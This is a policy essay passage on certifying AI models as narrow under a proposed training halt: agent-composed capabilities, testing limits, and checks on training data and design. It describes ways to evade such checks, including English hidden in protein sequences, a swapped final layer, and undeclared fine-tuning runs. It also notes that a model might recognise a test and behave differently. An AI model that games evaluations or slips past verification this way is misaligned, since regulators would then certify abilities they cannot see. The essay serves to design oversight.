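A certifier could test a model perfectly and still miss what it makes possible when combined with other models. Aviation approves a part and its installation separately for this reason, but a general AI agent can add a model to a larger system itself. In 2023, chemists in Switzerland and the United States connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, some of them narrow prediction programs. GPT-4 chose the tools and their order, and the system planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts.

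A halt on training would leave existing capable agents in place, and they could use any newly certified model.

Testing every combination of certified models is impossible. With 200 models, there are 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. A more practical test would give each new model to one strong general agent and compare what the agent can do with and without it. A protein model should make the agent better at protein problems and leave its scores in other fields, such as law and programming, about the same. If those scores rose as well, the model would be contributing something more general. The certifier would have to repeat the test whenever a better agent appeared, and the test would still miss effects that need several narrow models at once.

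Some models would pass this test and still weaken a halt. Google, for example, has used a specialised AI system to lay out the components of its AI chips. The system is narrow by almost any definition, but better chips make it cheaper to train general models. A certifier who assessed only narrowness would have no grounds to refuse it, so the law would need a separate rule for models that help to build AI.

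### No accidents to expose a wrong certificate

People in aviation find many of their mistakes once aircraft are in service. Suppose a new airliner makes three million flights without a fatal crash. By the 3/n rule, its fatal crash rate is at most about one per million flights. This estimate is trustworthy because the flights are a fair sample of how airlines use the aircraft. A test bank for narrowness can't provide such a sample of how a model is used. When an aircraft's certificate is wrong, as it was for the 737 MAX, wreckage and flight recorders also help investigators find out why.

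An overly broad model may not cause accidents or complaints, so a narrowness certifier would get almost no information about its own errors. The first clear sign of a wrong certificate might be the event that the halt was meant to prevent. After issuing 500 certificates, the certifier couldn't tell whether all of them were right or 50 were wrong. It also couldn't learn which of its tests best predict trouble, whereas the FAA has learned this from decades of investigations.

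The certifier could get some of the missing information by paying outsiders who make a certified model do something outside its field. Volkswagen's case supports this, since the people who exposed it were outside the approval system and had their own equipment. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, because a developer's employees may know about an extra ability long before any tester does. Both measures would uncover errors without showing how many remain, and outsiders who found a valuable ability might earn more by keeping it to themselves.

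### Certifying what went into the model

If nobody can test for every ability, a certifier could check how the developer made the model. The certifier would certify that the training data came from one field, that the developer trained the model from scratch, and that the design allows only certain kinds of input and output. This would be a design standard, like one that sets the gauge of a water pipe. Certification of aviation software already works in a similar way, since most of DO-178C's objectives concern how engineers write and check the code.

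The strongest argument for certifying a model by its training data and design is that the certificate is harder to overturn. A better prompting method can reveal that a model writes code, but it can't change what the model was trained on. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently, which wouldn't affect an inspection of its training data. The certifier could also approve the data and design before training starts, which is when MIRI's Director-General would have to decide on a carve-out.

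Statistics also work better here, because the certifier can have a complete list to sample from. Researchers have proposed that developers save copies of a model at regular points during training, along with the data used between them. An inspector could then repeat randomly chosen segments of the run and check whether the results match, allowing for small differences between chips. If a run has 1,000 segments and the inspector repeats 60 without finding a mismatch, then by the 3/n rule at most about 5% of the segments could be false. The check would take about 6% of the original computation.

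Five per cent is still a lot, because fine-tuning the largest ESM3 on 300 million tokens, the hypothetical run that cost less than $600, would take about a sixth of one segment. The inspector would have only a 6% chance of picking that segment, so it should always repeat the last segment, confirm that the result matches the released weights, and check the data centre's logs for computation that the developer didn't declare.

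Sampling isn't enough to check the data either. If an inspector read 3,000 random entries from a dataset the size of ESM3's (771 billion tokens) and found no English, the dataset could still contain about 770 million tokens of English, assuming the entries are of similar length. Software can scan the whole dataset instead, and protein sequences are easy to scan because they use about twenty letters, one for each amino acid. But someone determined to cheat could encode English in those letters. Comparing the sequences with public databases would catch only some of it, because many genuine proteins don't resemble any on record.

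Restrictions on outputs are the easiest to check, and the weakest by themselves. The collision-avoidance network can give only five answers, but a developer could replace the last layer of a large language model with one that gives the same five. The modified model would look equally narrow from outside, yet anyone with the weights could put a text layer back and have most of a general model. The certifier has to know the model's history to tell the two networks apart.

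The main objection to certifying inputs is that the link between data and abilities is only partly understood. Language models learned arithmetic and translation from text that nobody had selected to teach either. In the protein experiments, fine-tuning on permitted data restored part of an ability that the filter had removed. Such unexpected abilities have mostly been closely related to the training data, and a model that has seen only proteins is very unlikely to learn English from them. Certifying inputs is much less convincing for a driving model, because its videos are full of road signs, shopfronts and people, and so cover far more than driving.

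Certifying a model by its inputs would also exclude some useful models. A speech transcription model needs a large amount of language data to do its one job, so it could never qualify under a strict rule on training data, even though the Commission's guidelines count it as narrow if it can do nothing else competently.

A certifier could deal with this by basing the amount of testing on the model's inputs. A model trained from scratch on a single kind of scientific data, with similarly narrow outputs, might need only a modest set of tests to catch mistakes and fraud. A transcription or driving model would need much more testing, including fine-tuning and trials with a general agent, and the certifier might require it to stay on approved servers. The certifier would refuse any model that began as a general one, regardless of its test scores.
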